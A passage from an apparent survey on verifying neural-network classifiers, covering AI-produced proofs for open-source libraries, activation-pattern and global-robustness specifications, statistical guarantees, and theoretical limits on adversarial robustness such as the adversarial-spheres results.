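Proofs of that kind already exist on a large scale for ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company's AI model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 test programs and show that each one exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, on any input under 64 MB.

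The number of possible inputs is far larger than for any image classifier. A file of 64 million bytes can have about 10^154,000,000 different contents, compared with some 10^3780 images in a CIFAR-10 ball. Yet the legal set can be defined in one line as every string of bytes up to the size limit, so nobody has to decide whether a file is realistic. The required result is the same for every input, so no label rule is needed.

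According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, the team automatically converted the libraries' existing fuzz tests into specifications. Fuzz tests run a program on large numbers of random inputs and check for crashes. Claude then proved that no input within the size limit causes a failure. The proofs total about 180 million lines for Rocq, a program that checks proofs. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed, including one in the widely used library libexpat that let certain inputs overflow a buffer.

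Because these proofs are about compiled code, they avoid much of the gap that Szász and colleagues found between a theoretical network and its deployed version. They still rely on a model of the processor (RISC-V) and the operating system (Linux).

A program that never crashes may still give wrong answers, and most of the proofs do not address that. For the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a data-compression library, Claude also proved that the code does what a published standard, RFC 1950, requires, so the standard served as the label rule.

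## Covering legitimate inputs that nobody has collected

A verified ball covers altered copies of one known input, but most inputs a classifier receives in use are new and can be far from any known input. In an MNIST example from Geng and colleagues, a test image of a 1 lies 0.5294 from its nearest training image. A verified ball around that training image cannot extend even half that distance, because the network classifies an altered copy only 0.2 away as an 8.

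A more robust network would not close this gap, because balls with a radius of 0.5 or more overlap and would require different labels for the same input. The test image is not unusual. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* measured the distance from each MNIST test image to the image closest to it. The smallest distance was 0.33, and most were much larger. MNIST has these gaps even with 60,000 training images of ten simple shapes, so collecting more examples is unlikely to fill the gaps in richer data.

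Researchers have tried several ways to make claims about inputs far from every known example. They can describe a class by what happens inside the network, prove a property of all pairs of nearby inputs, state a relation that the classifier's answers must obey, or bound the probability of failure by sampling.

### Describing a class by its active neurons

Geng and colleagues start from the observation that two images of the same digit can differ greatly in their pixels and still switch on many of the same neurons. A neuron here is a ReLU unit. It is active when its output is positive and inactive when its output is zero. A neural activation pattern consists of a set A of neurons that must be active and a set D of neurons that must be inactive. All other neurons may be in either state. The pattern defines a region of the input space:

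R(A, D) = {x : x activates every neuron in A and no neuron in D}.

This region can be much larger than a norm ball and need not be a box.

To find a pattern for a class, Geng and colleagues pass all the training images of that class through the network and count how many activate each neuron. They choose a number δ between 0.5 and 1. They put a neuron in A if at least a share δ of the images activate it, and in D if at most a share 1 − δ do. They leave all other neurons out of the pattern.

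A small example from Geng and colleagues has six neurons and ten points in one class. All ten points agree on five of the neurons, but two activate the sixth and eight do not. With δ = 1, the pattern fixes only the five neurons, and all ten points follow it. With δ = 0.8, the sixth neuron joins D, the set of neurons that must be inactive, and only eight points follow the pattern. Lowering δ adds conditions and shrinks the region, although Geng and colleagues call δ a "relaxing factor".

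On MNIST they used a network with four layers of 256 neurons. These are the results for the digit 1, which has 1,135 test images:

| δ | Test images of a 1 that follow the pattern | Test images of other digits that follow it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1,124 | 8 |
| 0.99 | 959 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 456 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 126 | 0 |

The first column falls steeply because the exclusions add up. At δ = 0.99, each neuron in the pattern may exclude up to 1% of the training images, and the pattern contains hundreds of neurons.

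Geng and colleagues then used a verifier, Marabou, to check whether any input that follows the pattern gets a class other than 1. The pattern makes this check easier because it fixes the state of many ReLU units that the verifier might otherwise have to split into cases. For δ = 0.99, Marabou proved that no input in the whole input space follows the pattern and gets another class. For δ = 1, the pattern covered too large a region, and even within 0.2 of one image of a 1, Marabou found inputs that followed the pattern but got the class 0, 2, 8 or 9.

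The proved region contains 959 of the 1,135 test images of a 1, or 84%, whereas balls around training images contain none of them. The 84% applies only to this digit, although the summary of the work gives it as a figure for MNIST, and the 959 images are less than a tenth of the whole test set. At δ = 0.99, the patterns for the other nine digits contain between 71% and 82% of their test images. Geng and colleagues proved that no input can follow two of the ten patterns, but they proved that the answer is correct over a whole region only for the digit 1.

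### A region that depends on the network

A specification should define what the network must do, but an activation pattern depends on the network's existing behavior. Retraining the network changes its neurons and therefore the region the pattern defines. A buyer can't write such a requirement before the developer trains the network, or use one pattern to compare two networks.

It is also unclear what the proof adds for a new image. To find out whether the image follows the pattern, the user has to run the network on it, and that run already gives the answer "1". For the answer to be correct, every image that follows the pattern must really be a 1, which Marabou cannot check. The evidence for this is that all 959 test images that follow the pattern are labeled 1. By the 3/n rule, probably fewer than about 0.3% of ordinary digits that follow the pattern are not 1s. Images that no one would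 write may also follow the pattern, and the test set does not include those.

A more serious problem is that the proved region leaves out legal inputs that the network misclassifies. The altered 1 that the network calls an 8 made the verification necessary, and it is a legal input because it still looks like a 1. The proof is correct but does not cover this input, because the network classifies every input in the proved region as a 1.

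The same problem affects a second set of results, in which Geng and colleagues combined patterns with norm balls. They took seven MNIST inputs from a verification competition whose balls were known to contain adversarial examples, and verified only the part of each ball that follows the pattern for the input's class. With δ = 0.99, the proof succeeded for six of the seven inputs at a radius of 0.3, several times the largest radius in that competition. But the network still misclassifies the adversarial examples in the balls, which the combined specification no longer covers.

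At the extreme, one could choose the region {x : f(x) = 1}, the set of all inputs that the network f assigns to class 1. Proving that f assigns class 1 throughout this region is trivial, however bad the network is. A large region is therefore of little use unless there is independent evidence that its inputs belong to the class.

Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024) later enlarged these regions in *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*. They start with the δ = 0.99 pattern, remove one neuron at a time, and keep a removal if Marabou can still prove that every input following the shorter pattern gets the right class. For the digit 1, this cut the pattern from 745 neurons to 491 and raised the share of test images that follow it from 70.11% to 98.59%. (The earlier paper reported a starting share of 84% at the same δ, so the two papers' figures are not directly comparable.) The method took 745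 calls to the verifier. A faster version, which removes random groups of neurons, took 27 calls and reached 93.68%.

This is a large gain in coverage, but it also brings the region closer to the trivial one. The network assigns every image in a proved region to that region's class, so the share of a digit's images in the region can't exceed the network's accuracy on that digit. The 2024 paper also reports that, for a breast-cancer classifier with 95.61% accuracy, the shortened patterns cover 95.35% of the test cases in one class and 94.37% in the other. These regions seem to contain nearly every test case the network classifies correctly. A shorter pattern can also admit more inputs that belong to another class, so it also matters how many test images of other classes follow the pattern.

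Even with plenty of data, a pattern may miss much of a class. In one two-dimensional slice of the ACAS Xu problem, the researchers could map the whole "weak left" region. Balls around three reference points covered 4.23% of it, and a pattern mined from the same three points covered 10.61%. A shortened pattern mined from the entire region covered only 32.43%.

Some correct networks have no useful activation pattern. The repaired two-number network, with the constant 0.35, classifies every legal input correctly. But (0.9, 0.1), which belongs to class 1, and (0.2, 0.1), which belongs to class 0, both activate its first unit and leave the second inactive. No activation pattern can separate them, because the answer depends on how large the first unit's output is.

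In the 2023 paper, one test image is labeled 7 but follows a pattern for the digit 1. Geng and colleagues say this is the verified pattern, δ = 0.99, but by their own count no image of another digit follows it. Eight follow the δ = 1 pattern, which failed verification, so the image probably belongs to that one. Geng and colleagues argue that such images are mislabeled, and MNIST does contain label errors. But the pattern comes from the same network whose answer is in question, so it is not independent evidence about the label, and a person has to look at the image and decide. If the writer meant a 7, a proof that the network answers 1 throughout a region containing this image would guarantee a mistake.

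Patterns may be more useful as a run-time check, with the system abstaining on any input that doesn't follow the pattern for its predicted class. The 2024 paper tried something similar on VGG-19, an ImageNet network too large for current verifiers to prove anything about its patterns. The estimated patterns covered about 40% of each class's training images on average. The researchers used standard attacks to make 100 misclassified copies of each covered image. None of the copies followed the pattern they were compared with, but that seems to have been the pattern for the image's original class. A system in use would have only the network's predicted class, so it would have to compare the copy with that class's pattern. The attacks also weren't designed to produce images that follow a pattern.

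### Global robustness

Global robustness concerns all pairs of nearby inputs in a domain X, instead of the neighbourhood of one reference input:

for every x and y in X, if ‖x − y‖ ≤ ε, then f(x) = f(y).

The definition contains no reference inputs and no labels, so it applies equally to inputs that nobody has collected.

In this plain form, however, it rules out every useful classifier on a connected domain. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, explain that two inputs on opposite sides of a decision boundary can be arbitrarily close together. If we gradually turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, the classifier's answer has to change at some point.

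The plain definition can hold if X has gaps between the classes. In the two-number task, legal pairs of different classes are at least 0.4 apart, because at least one number must move from the low range to the high one. The repaired network therefore satisfies the definition on the legal set for every ε below 0.4. For photographs, nobody can write down such a domain, because that would require an exact definition of the legal inputs.

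Athavale and colleagues instead use the network's confidence. A standard formula called softmax converts the scores for the classes into positive numbers that add up to 1, and the largest of these is the confidence, conf(x). They consider two versions of global robustness with a threshold τ:

- Asymmetric: if conf(x) > τ, every y within ε of x gets the same class as x.
- Symmetric: if conf(x) > τ and conf(y) > τ, and y is within ε of x, both get the same class.

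In one of their examples, the input is a single number. The classifier puts positive numbers in one class and negative numbers in another, and its confidence exceeds 0.75 when the number is more than about 1.10 from zero. Confident inputs of different classes are therefore at least about 2.2 apart, so the symmetric version holds for ε = 1.5 and τ = 0.75. The asymmetric version fails because the classifier is confident about 1.1 but puts −0.4, which is 1.5 away, in the other class.

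The symmetric version suits a system that abstains whenever its confidence is τ or lower. If the system accepts an input, any altered copy within ε either gets the same class or is rejected. Tramèr's detectors have a similar guarantee around individual reference inputs, but this guarantee holds for every input in the domain. With the asymmetric version, if one run of the network on a new input gives a confidence above τ, every input within ε of it gets the same class, and the user doesn't need to run the verifier again.

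The proof is harder, however, because it involves two inputs at once. The verifier can treat them as the inputs of two copies of the same network, but separate limits on the two copies are too loose. If a unit's output can vary by 1, separate limits allow the copies to differ by 1 even when their inputs are identical. Athavale and colleagues' tool, TwoSafe, therefore carries limits from layer to layer on both the individual copies and the difference between them. If the result is inconclusive, it splits the region and tries again.

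TwoSafe had up to two hours for each problem. The table shows the lowest confidence threshold at which it found a proof.

| Network | Inputs | ReLU units | ε | Lowest τ, asymmetric | Lowest τ, symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle detector at CERN | 16 | 80 | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| ACAS Xu, part of the domain | 5 | 300 | 0.001 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Human activity from sensors | 561 | 500 | 0.001 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
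| Human activity from sensors | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.9 |

The previous verifier for these properties had handled networks with at most 15 ReLU units. Network size is again a poor guide to how hard a proof is. The activity network is the largest, but at ε = 0.001 and τ = 0.6 its asymmetric proof took 1.4 seconds, while the ACAS Xu proof at τ = 0.7 took almost two hours. The activity network's developers had trained it with a penalty on large weights, which probably made the proof faster.

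The proofs for the activity network cover its entire input range, but only for small changes. Inputs run from −1 to 1, so a change of 0.001 is only 0.05% of the range. At ε = 0.01 and τ = 0.6, TwoSafe found two nearby inputs with confident but different answers. For ACAS Xu, the domain includes only distant, slow intruders and a fast ownship, which is about one five-thousandth of the full domain by volume.

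Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, work with much larger networks, of up to 9,518 neurons. Their definition of global robustness sets a fixed limit on how much one output can differ between inputs at most ε apart, instead of requiring the same class. This suits a controller, such as one that sets a car's speed, because similar situations should lead to similar actions. Their tool, SABRE, first runs an existing verifier and then splits the hard problems into cases. It settled 319 of 817 problems this way.

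For images, however, the domain in these problems is small. Both images must lie in a box around a chosen seed image, where each pixel may differ from the seed's by at most 2/256 to 12/256, depending on the problem. A proof therefore covers pairs of altered copies of one collected image, and it extends to new images no better than a proof over a norm ball does. No proof in either paper covers all photographs of a given kind. The ACAS Xu problems use the wider domains of the original benchmark.

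A network can be globally robust without being correct. A network that gives every input the same class passes both confidence tests, as does a robust network with the names of two classes swapped. A network whose confidence never exceeds τ also passes, because the tests apply only above τ. A developer who reports a global proof should therefore also report how often the network's confidence exceeds τ on ordinary inputs, and how often those confident answers are right.

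### Relations that need no label

People often know how the answers to two inputs should be related, even when they don't know either answer. Christakis, Eniser and colleagues (2022), in *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models*, give an example from a bank's credit screening. If the model denies a person a loan, it should still deny the loan after the person's income falls. As a formula, the requirement is:

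for every x and x′ that differ only in income, with x′ lower: if f(x) = deny, then f(x′) = deny.

The credit rule applies to every possible applicant, including those the bank has never met, and nobody has to decide whether any particular applicant deserves a loan. Christakis and colleagues call a requirement that compares k runs of a program a k-safety property. The credit rule and global robustness are both 2-safety properties because they compare two runs.

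In another of their examples, adding negative comments to a hotel review should not make the predicted opinion more positive. In a third, a program lands a simulated spacecraft. Lowering the ground gives the program more time, so it should not reduce the number of successful landings. Because the simulation is random, they compare ten landings on the original ground with ten on the lowered ground, so k = 20. Some of their relations do use a label. For example, one requires a network that classifies a blurred digit correctly to also classify the sharp version correctly.

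Christakis and colleagues wrote 30 such properties for six datasets, tested each with 5,000 generated cases, and found violations of 24. Of the six properties with no violations found, four involved features that almost never affected the models' answers, so they held trivially. The tests can refute a property but not prove it, and Christakis and colleagues leave verification tools for such properties to future work.

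Verifiers can already prove some relations. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes a verification toolbox that can check whether a model's answer changes when only a sensitive attribute of a person changes. On a census dataset, the toolbox proved that the answer stays the same for 87% to 89% of the sampled records. When the other features could also change by 0.10, the share fell to 22% for one network and 27% for another. Each proof starts from one person's record, so the percentages only estimate how often the answer would stay the same for people outside the dataset.

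Developers can also build some relations into the network. Suppose a ReLU network computes a single score for granting a loan, and no weight on any path from the income input to that score is negative. A ReLU unit's output never falls when its input rises, so the score can't fall when income rises. The credit rule then holds for every applicant, and developers don't need a verifier to check it, though the restriction may make the network less accurate.

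A model that denies everyone a loan also satisfies the credit rule. Christakis and colleagues point out that accuracy and these properties are separate, since a perfectly accurate model could violate a property that a less accurate one satisfies. (If the accuracy extended to all legal inputs, a violation would mean that the property itself was wrong.)

A relation can still extend a correct label from a known input to unknown ones. Suppose experts agree that the bank should deny a certain applicant, and the network denies them. If the correct decisions and the network both follow the credit rule, the network is also right about every otherwise identical applicant with a lower income. The norm-ball assumption extends a label in the same way, but only over a distance of ε, while the credit rule extends it down to an income of zero.

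### Guarantees from random samples

In the statistical approach, the user chooses a probability distribution, draws inputs from it and bounds the probability that the classifier will fail on the next input from the same distribution. The 3/n bound is the simplest example. Such a bound does not guarantee that the classifier is right on every input.

NNV3 includes a more elaborate method for networks too large for an exact proof. It trains a simpler model to approximate the network and measures the approximation's error on a separate sample, called the calibration set. It then enlarges the simpler model's set of possible outputs by a margin based on that error. If the enlarged set contains no unsafe output, the tool reports that the property holds.

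Tumlin and colleagues tried this on TinyYOLO, a network that detects objects in images, with pixel changes of up to 1/255. They picked three of the benchmark's 72 properties at random. The method reported that all three held and took about two minutes for each. It used 9,230 calibration samples per property to reach 0.999 coverage and 0.999 confidence.

Coverage of 0.999 means that a new input from the same distribution has at least a 99.9% chance of producing an output inside the enlarged set. But the calibration set is random, so an unlucky draw could make the enlarged set too small to reach that coverage. Confidence of 0.999 means that the chance of such a draw is at most 0.1%.

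The enlarged set may therefore leave out the outputs of up to 0.1% of inputs, as measured by the sampling distribution, and some of those outputs may be unsafe. This could be an acceptable risk for a network exposed only to random noise of the kind sampled, but an attacker may search for the inputs that produce the unsafe outputs. Each ball also carries a small chance that its coverage is lower than stated, so a developer who ran the method on 10,000 balls should expect up to ten of them to fall short.

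For a single property, the user can get the same guarantee with fewer samples by simply drawing inputs, running the original network and counting unsafe outputs. If more than 0.1% of inputs were unsafe, the chance of seeing none in 6,905 draws would be below 0.1%, because 0.999^6,905 is about 0.001. But the enlarged set describes nearly all the outputs at once, so the user can check further conditions on it without new samples.

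In the TinyYOLO experiment, each sample came from the region of a single property, so the guarantee concerns small changes to one image. To learn about new images, the user has to sample them from the place where the system will work, and someone has to label them to check whether the answers are correct. The method then becomes an ordinary test on a random sample, with the same limits.

### Comparing and combining the routes

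| Route | What it assumes about unseen inputs | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Verified balls around examples | They lie within ε of an example and share its class | Correctness, if the assumption holds |
| Verified activation pattern | They follow the pattern, and everything that follows it belongs to the class | The network's answer; correctness only if the assumption holds |
| Global robustness | They lie in the stated domain | Consistency between nearby inputs |
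| Relation between inputs | They lie in the stated domain, and the correct answers obey the relation | Consistency with the relation |
| Random labelled sample | They come from the same source as the sample | Correctness for most inputs, with a stated confidence |

Only the labelled sample gives direct evidence of whether the classifier is correct on inputs far from every known example, because the other methods either assume the correct class or ignore it. But a sample gives little evidence about attacks, so it works well alongside a global proof, which covers every small change an attacker could make.

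Suppose a developer draws 3,000 new inputs at random from the place of use, has people label them, and finds that the network classifies every one correctly with confidence above τ. By the 3/n rule, the developer can be 95% confident that the network will do the same for at least 99.9% of future inputs from that source. If a verifier has also proved the asymmetric version of global robustness, the network's answer stays the same when an attacker changes any of those inputs by up to ε. The answer also stays correct if the change doesn't alter the input's correct class.

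The developer could support the same 99.9% figure by proving local robustness for all 3,000 balls. Certified robustness, the percentage that Le and Cao studied, is an estimate of this kind. The global proof is harder, but it also lets the system identify which new answers are stable from the confidence alone.

So far, the combination is realistic only for networks about as small as the activity classifier, which has 500 ReLU units, and for changes of about 0.001. It also protects only against attackers who start from an input that the source would have produced. Attackers who can start from any legal input, like the contestants in the bird-or-bicycle challenge, may choose one that the source would almost never produce. The network may misclassify that input with high confidence, and the global proof would then guarantee the same mistake for everything within ε of it.

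## Theoretical limits on accuracy across the whole legal set

A verifier can prove a classifier right on every legal input only if such a classifier exists and someone can find it. Goodfellow and Papernot left open whether that is possible, asking whether the "no free lunch" theorem, a famous negative result about learning, has a counterpart for classifiers under attack. If it does, attackers may always have the advantage; otherwise, defenders may have it for a broad range of problems.

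The original theorem, which David Wolpert published in 1996, states that all classification algorithms have the same accuracy on new inputs when we average over all possible datasets. For example, suppose there are four possible inputs and two classes, and the training set contains three of the inputs. Two label rules agree with all three training labels but differ on the fourth input. Any prediction for that input is right under one rule and wrong under the other, so every algorithm averages 50% on it.

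Machine learning works because real label rules are not a random draw from all possible rules. Averaging over all possible rules is even less informative about attacks, because most of them give neighbouring inputs unrelated classes, so a tiny change to an image often changes its correct class. Goodfellow and Papernot pointed out that anyone who expects a classifier to ignore small changes has already excluded such rules. A limit on robustness therefore has to start from a narrower assumption about the data.

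### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), also known as *Adversarial Spheres*, uses a task whose legal set is exactly defined. Each input is a list of 500 numbers, treated as a point in 500-dimensional space. It is legal if its distance from the origin is exactly 1 (the inner class) or exactly 1.3 (the outer class). A program that compares this distance with 1.15 classifies every legal input correctly, even after an attacker moves the input by less than 0.15.

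Gilmer and colleagues trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million random points, then tested it on 10 million new points from each sphere, and it made no errors. By the 3/n rule, its error rate on either sphere is probably below 3 in 10 million. They then searched for errors by moving a point in small steps and returning it to its own sphere after each step, so that every point visited was legal and kept its class. Starting from random points on the inner sphere, the search found errors at an average distance of 0.18, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. Errors were so rare that 20 million test points included none, but a typical point was still much closer to an error than to any other test point.

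They also trained a simpler network, whose hidden units square their inputs. It answers "outer" when

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² > 1,

where z is a rotated copy of the input. This network is right on every legal input if every coefficient α lies between 1/1.3², or about 0.59, and 1. Checking 500 numbers therefore verifies it over the whole legal set. After training on a million points, it made no errors in 20 million tests, but well over half of its coefficients were outside the range. (The paper gives the number as 325 in one place and 394 in another.) A random point spreads its length almost evenly over the 500 directions, so the sum depends mainly on the average coefficient, and that was fine. An attacker can choose a point that lies entirely along one bad direction, where no other coefficient compensates.

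With 50 million training points, all 500 coefficients ended up in the right range, so a network can learn this task perfectly. But ordinary training does not reliably preserve a perfect solution. When Gilmer and colleagues started from correct coefficients, errors appeared within 1,000 steps of further training, because training reduces the average loss even if the worst case gets worse. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another method that works on the spheres, a near-perfect robust classifier based on distances between points. It uses the fact that two random points on a high-dimensional sphere are almost always about √2 times its radius apart.

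### Why rare errors lie close to most points

The cause is concentration of measure. In many high-dimensional spaces, nearly all of the probability lies within a short distance of any set that contains half of it. If we extend the northern hemisphere of a globe with radius 1 southwards by 0.1, the enlarged region covers 55% of the surface. On a sphere in 500 dimensions, the same extension covers at least 94.8%, by a formula used in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018). The squares of the 500 coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is about 1/√500, or 0.045, from zero. A point's height above the equator is one such coordinate, so almost every point is close to the equator, wherever we draw the equator.

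Suppose a classifier gets 1% of the inner sphere wrong, and the errors are arranged to be as far as possible from everything else. By an older theorem in geometry, the best arrangement is a single round cap around a pole. Heights on the sphere are close to normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.045, and the top 1% starts 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. The cap therefore starts at a height of 0.104, and a typical point, near height zero, is only about 0.1 away from it. On a circle, the same 1% could form one short arc, at an average distance of 1.25.

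For an error rate μ in n dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function, as in the randomized smoothing formula.

| Error rate on the inner sphere | Greatest average distance to an error (500 dimensions) |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.10 |
| 1 in a million | 0.21 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.27 |
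| 1 in a trillion | 0.31 |

Cutting the error rate by a factor of 10,000 only about doubles the distance, from 0.10 to 0.21. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs. Whenever they could measure a network's error rate, they found that the distance was close to this limit, so the network was about as robust as its error rate allowed.

The result for spheres need not hold for images. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of the images and is an average L2 distance of 6.59 away. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors only 1.3 away on average, much closer than the shape of the data requires. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, concludes that the geometry of spheres alone probably does not explain adversarial examples in practice.

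### Theorems for other kinds of data

*Limitations of Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2018) extends the argument to many other distributions and calls the result a strong "no free lunch" theorem. The theorem assumes that the inputs in each class satisfy Talagrand's transportation-cost inequality, which roughly means that they spread out like a bell curve with some noise level σ. Examples include normal distributions, uniform distributions on spheres, and images that a smooth generator makes from Gaussian noise. Unlike Wolpert's "no free lunch" theorem, this one does not average over datasets.

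Suppose a classifier has an error rate e above zero on such a class, and each input has n values. The critical change per value is

ε* = σ√(2 ln(1/e)/n).

Beyond ε*, the limit on accuracy under attack falls rapidly, reaching the error rate e at 2ε*. For an error rate of 1% and the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, ε* is about 0.055σ. If an attacker can change every value by 0.11σ, or 2ε*, a classifier with 99% accuracy classifies at most 1% of inputs correctly.

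Dohmatob attacked an MNIST network with larger and larger input changes to see whether real data might meet the condition. The network's accuracy fell slowly at first and then steeply, as the theorem predicts. This is weak evidence that the data meet the condition, because the theorem limits every classifier, and a single fragile network could produce the same curve for other reasons.

Dohmatob's theorem does not apply to a classifier without errors. Shafahi and colleagues remove that exception for images whose pixel values run from 0 to 1. They assume that no class is too dense at any point. Let U be the highest probability density of a class, which is 1 if its images are spread evenly over the whole input space. If the classifier assigns that class to at most half of the input space, then at least a share

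1 − U·e^(−πε²)/(2πε)

of the class's images are either misclassified or within an L2 distance ε of an input that gets another answer. (The exponent includes a correction by Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*.) With U = 1 and ε = 1, the share is 99.3%, however many pixels there are. Changing one pixel from black to white is already a distance of 1.

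The result depends heavily on U. Suppose each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 class is spread evenly over half of its range. Then U is 2^3072, and the formula gives no guarantee until ε reaches about 26, nearly half the distance between opposite corners of the input space. Real images are probably much more restricted, since neighbouring pixels tend to be similar.

Shafahi and colleagues also enlarged MNIST by copying each pixel into a block of identical pixels. They proved that if a change of a certain size can defeat every classifier on the original images, the corresponding size for the enlarged images grows in proportion to their width. Extra pixels alone therefore don't make a classifier harder to defend. They call the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable "ill-posed" because the answer depends on the data, the attacker's strength and the distance measure.

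### Separation between the classes

A perfect classifier can have adversarial examples in Shafahi and colleagues' sense and still meet its specification. Suppose f(x) = h(x) for every legal input, and a small change turns x into x′, which the classifier puts in a different class. If x′ is legal, that different class is correct, and if x′ is illegal, it has no correct class, so the classifier has made a mistake only if the specification also requires the same answer throughout a ball around x.

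A fully accurate and robust classifier can exist if and only if legal inputs of different classes are more than 2ε apart. This condition, called separation, keeps the balls of radius ε around those inputs from overlapping, so no point is required to have two labels.

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* proves that separation is enough, using a classifier that gives each input the class of the nearest legal input. If an attacker moves a legal input x by at most ε, the result is within ε of x but more than ε from every legal input of another class, so the answer stays correct. The paper also measures the smallest L∞ distance between images of different classes in four datasets to find out whether real data are separated.

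| Dataset | Smallest distance within the training set | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image | 2ε at a typical radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.01 |
| House numbers | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.062 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.062 |
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.2 |

Every distance is greater than 2ε, but at a radius of 0.4, the largest commonly used for MNIST, the balls around the closest pair of training images would overlap. The researchers left out a few faulty training images, including some that appear twice under different labels.

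These measurements are good evidence about the four datasets but weaker about a legal set. Adding images can reduce the smallest distance between classes but never increase it, and curated collections contain few borderline cases. The paper acknowledges that the classes may be closer together in the full distribution. The classifier in the proof also requires access to every legal input. With only a training set, it becomes an ordinary nearest-neighbour classifier, which has no such guarantee on new images.

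*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) states a related condition in terms of volume. Suppose a classifier is correct throughout the L2 ball of radius ε around all but a fraction δ of its inputs. Then at least one class must have a fraction 1 − δ of its inputs inside a region of volume at most C·e^(−nε), where n is the input dimension and the constant C depends on the classifier. This is because the inputs whose whole ball is classified correctly lie at least ε inside the region the classifier assigns to their class, and in high dimensions nearly all of a region's volume is close to its surface. For example, removing the outer tenth of the radius of a 3,072-dimensional ball leaves less than 10^−140 of its volume.

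Small volume is necessary for a robust classifier to exist but not sufficient, because two classes could share the same small region. Pal and colleagues prove that a robust classifier exists if each class is concentrated in its own region and each region, enlarged by 2ε, contains few inputs from other classes. This is the earlier separation condition, relaxed to allow a few exceptions.

The two spheres show that the positive and negative theorems are compatible, because the first depends on the distance between classes and the second on how points are spread within each class. The spheres have no volume and are 0.3 apart, so a perfect classifier exists even when an attacker can move inputs by almost 0.15. But the points are spread evenly over each sphere, so a classifier with even a tiny error rate has errors close to most points.

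Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured that spread for photographs of seeds, photographs of food and AI-generated pictures. For each class, they aligned a box with the directions in which its images vary most and calculated the volume needed to hold them all. For the seeds, the geometric mean of the box's sides was about 0.45 at 32 × 32 pixels and 0.05 at 96 × 96. With volumes this small, Shafahi and colleagues' formula gives a share below zero for realistic attacks, so it provides no guarantee. The boxes may be too small, because Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues made the 30,000 images in each seed class by rotating, cropping and filtering only 300 originals. They did not measure separation, and *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* notes that Pal and colleagues' theorem provides no way to check it for real data.

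Attacks nevertheless became easier as the resolution rose. To fool one of the seed classifiers on 90% of images, an attacker needed a mean squared change per pixel a tenth as large at 400 × 400 as at 64 × 64. The theorems about data do not explain this, so the networks may be partly responsible. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (2025) proves that various image networks with random weights have adversarial examples before any training. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open why attacks became easier.

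### How much data robustness needs

A robust classifier may exist even when a developer has too little data to find it. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, compared how much data a simple task requires with and without an attacker. Each input is a list of d numbers. One class is centred on a point θ and the other on −θ, where the entries of θ are typically about 1 in size. Each number also has normal noise with a standard deviation proportional to d^(1/4). Without an attacker, one labelled example is enough to reach 99% accuracy. If an attacker can change every number by up to ε, the number of examples has to grow roughly as ε²√d, whatever the learning algorithm.

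We can see why in a linear classifier, which multiplies each input number by a weight and adds the results. An attacker can shift the total by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. If the weights come from a single example, they consist mostly of noise. The effects of that noise largely cancel out on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can make them add up. Averaging n examples divides the noise in each weight by √n. The noise becomes harmless when ε·d^(1/4)/√n is small, which requires n to be well above ε²√d.

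Schmidt and colleagues' second task is much easier because every input number is either −1 or 1. Rounding each number to the nearer of the two removes any change smaller than 1, so one example is again enough. This may be why MNIST, whose pixels are nearly all black or white, has been the easiest image dataset to defend. On CIFAR-10, Schmidt and colleagues' network got almost all of the attacked training images right, but only 47% of the attacked test images.

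The extra examples do not all need labels. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, split the error under attack into ordinary mistakes and cases where the attack changes the classifier's answer. Measuring those changes requires no labels, so developers can reduce them with unlabelled data. However, *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) cites a proof that more data can widen the gap in accuracy between robust and ordinary models.

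*Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (2026) reports that, without any assumption about the distribution, learning a broad family of classifiers can take exponentially many examples. The family is defined by a limit on how many inputs lie near the classifiers' boundaries. This result resembles Wolpert's theorem, but it concerns a restricted family of classifiers instead of all possible label rules.

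### The cost in ordinary accuracy

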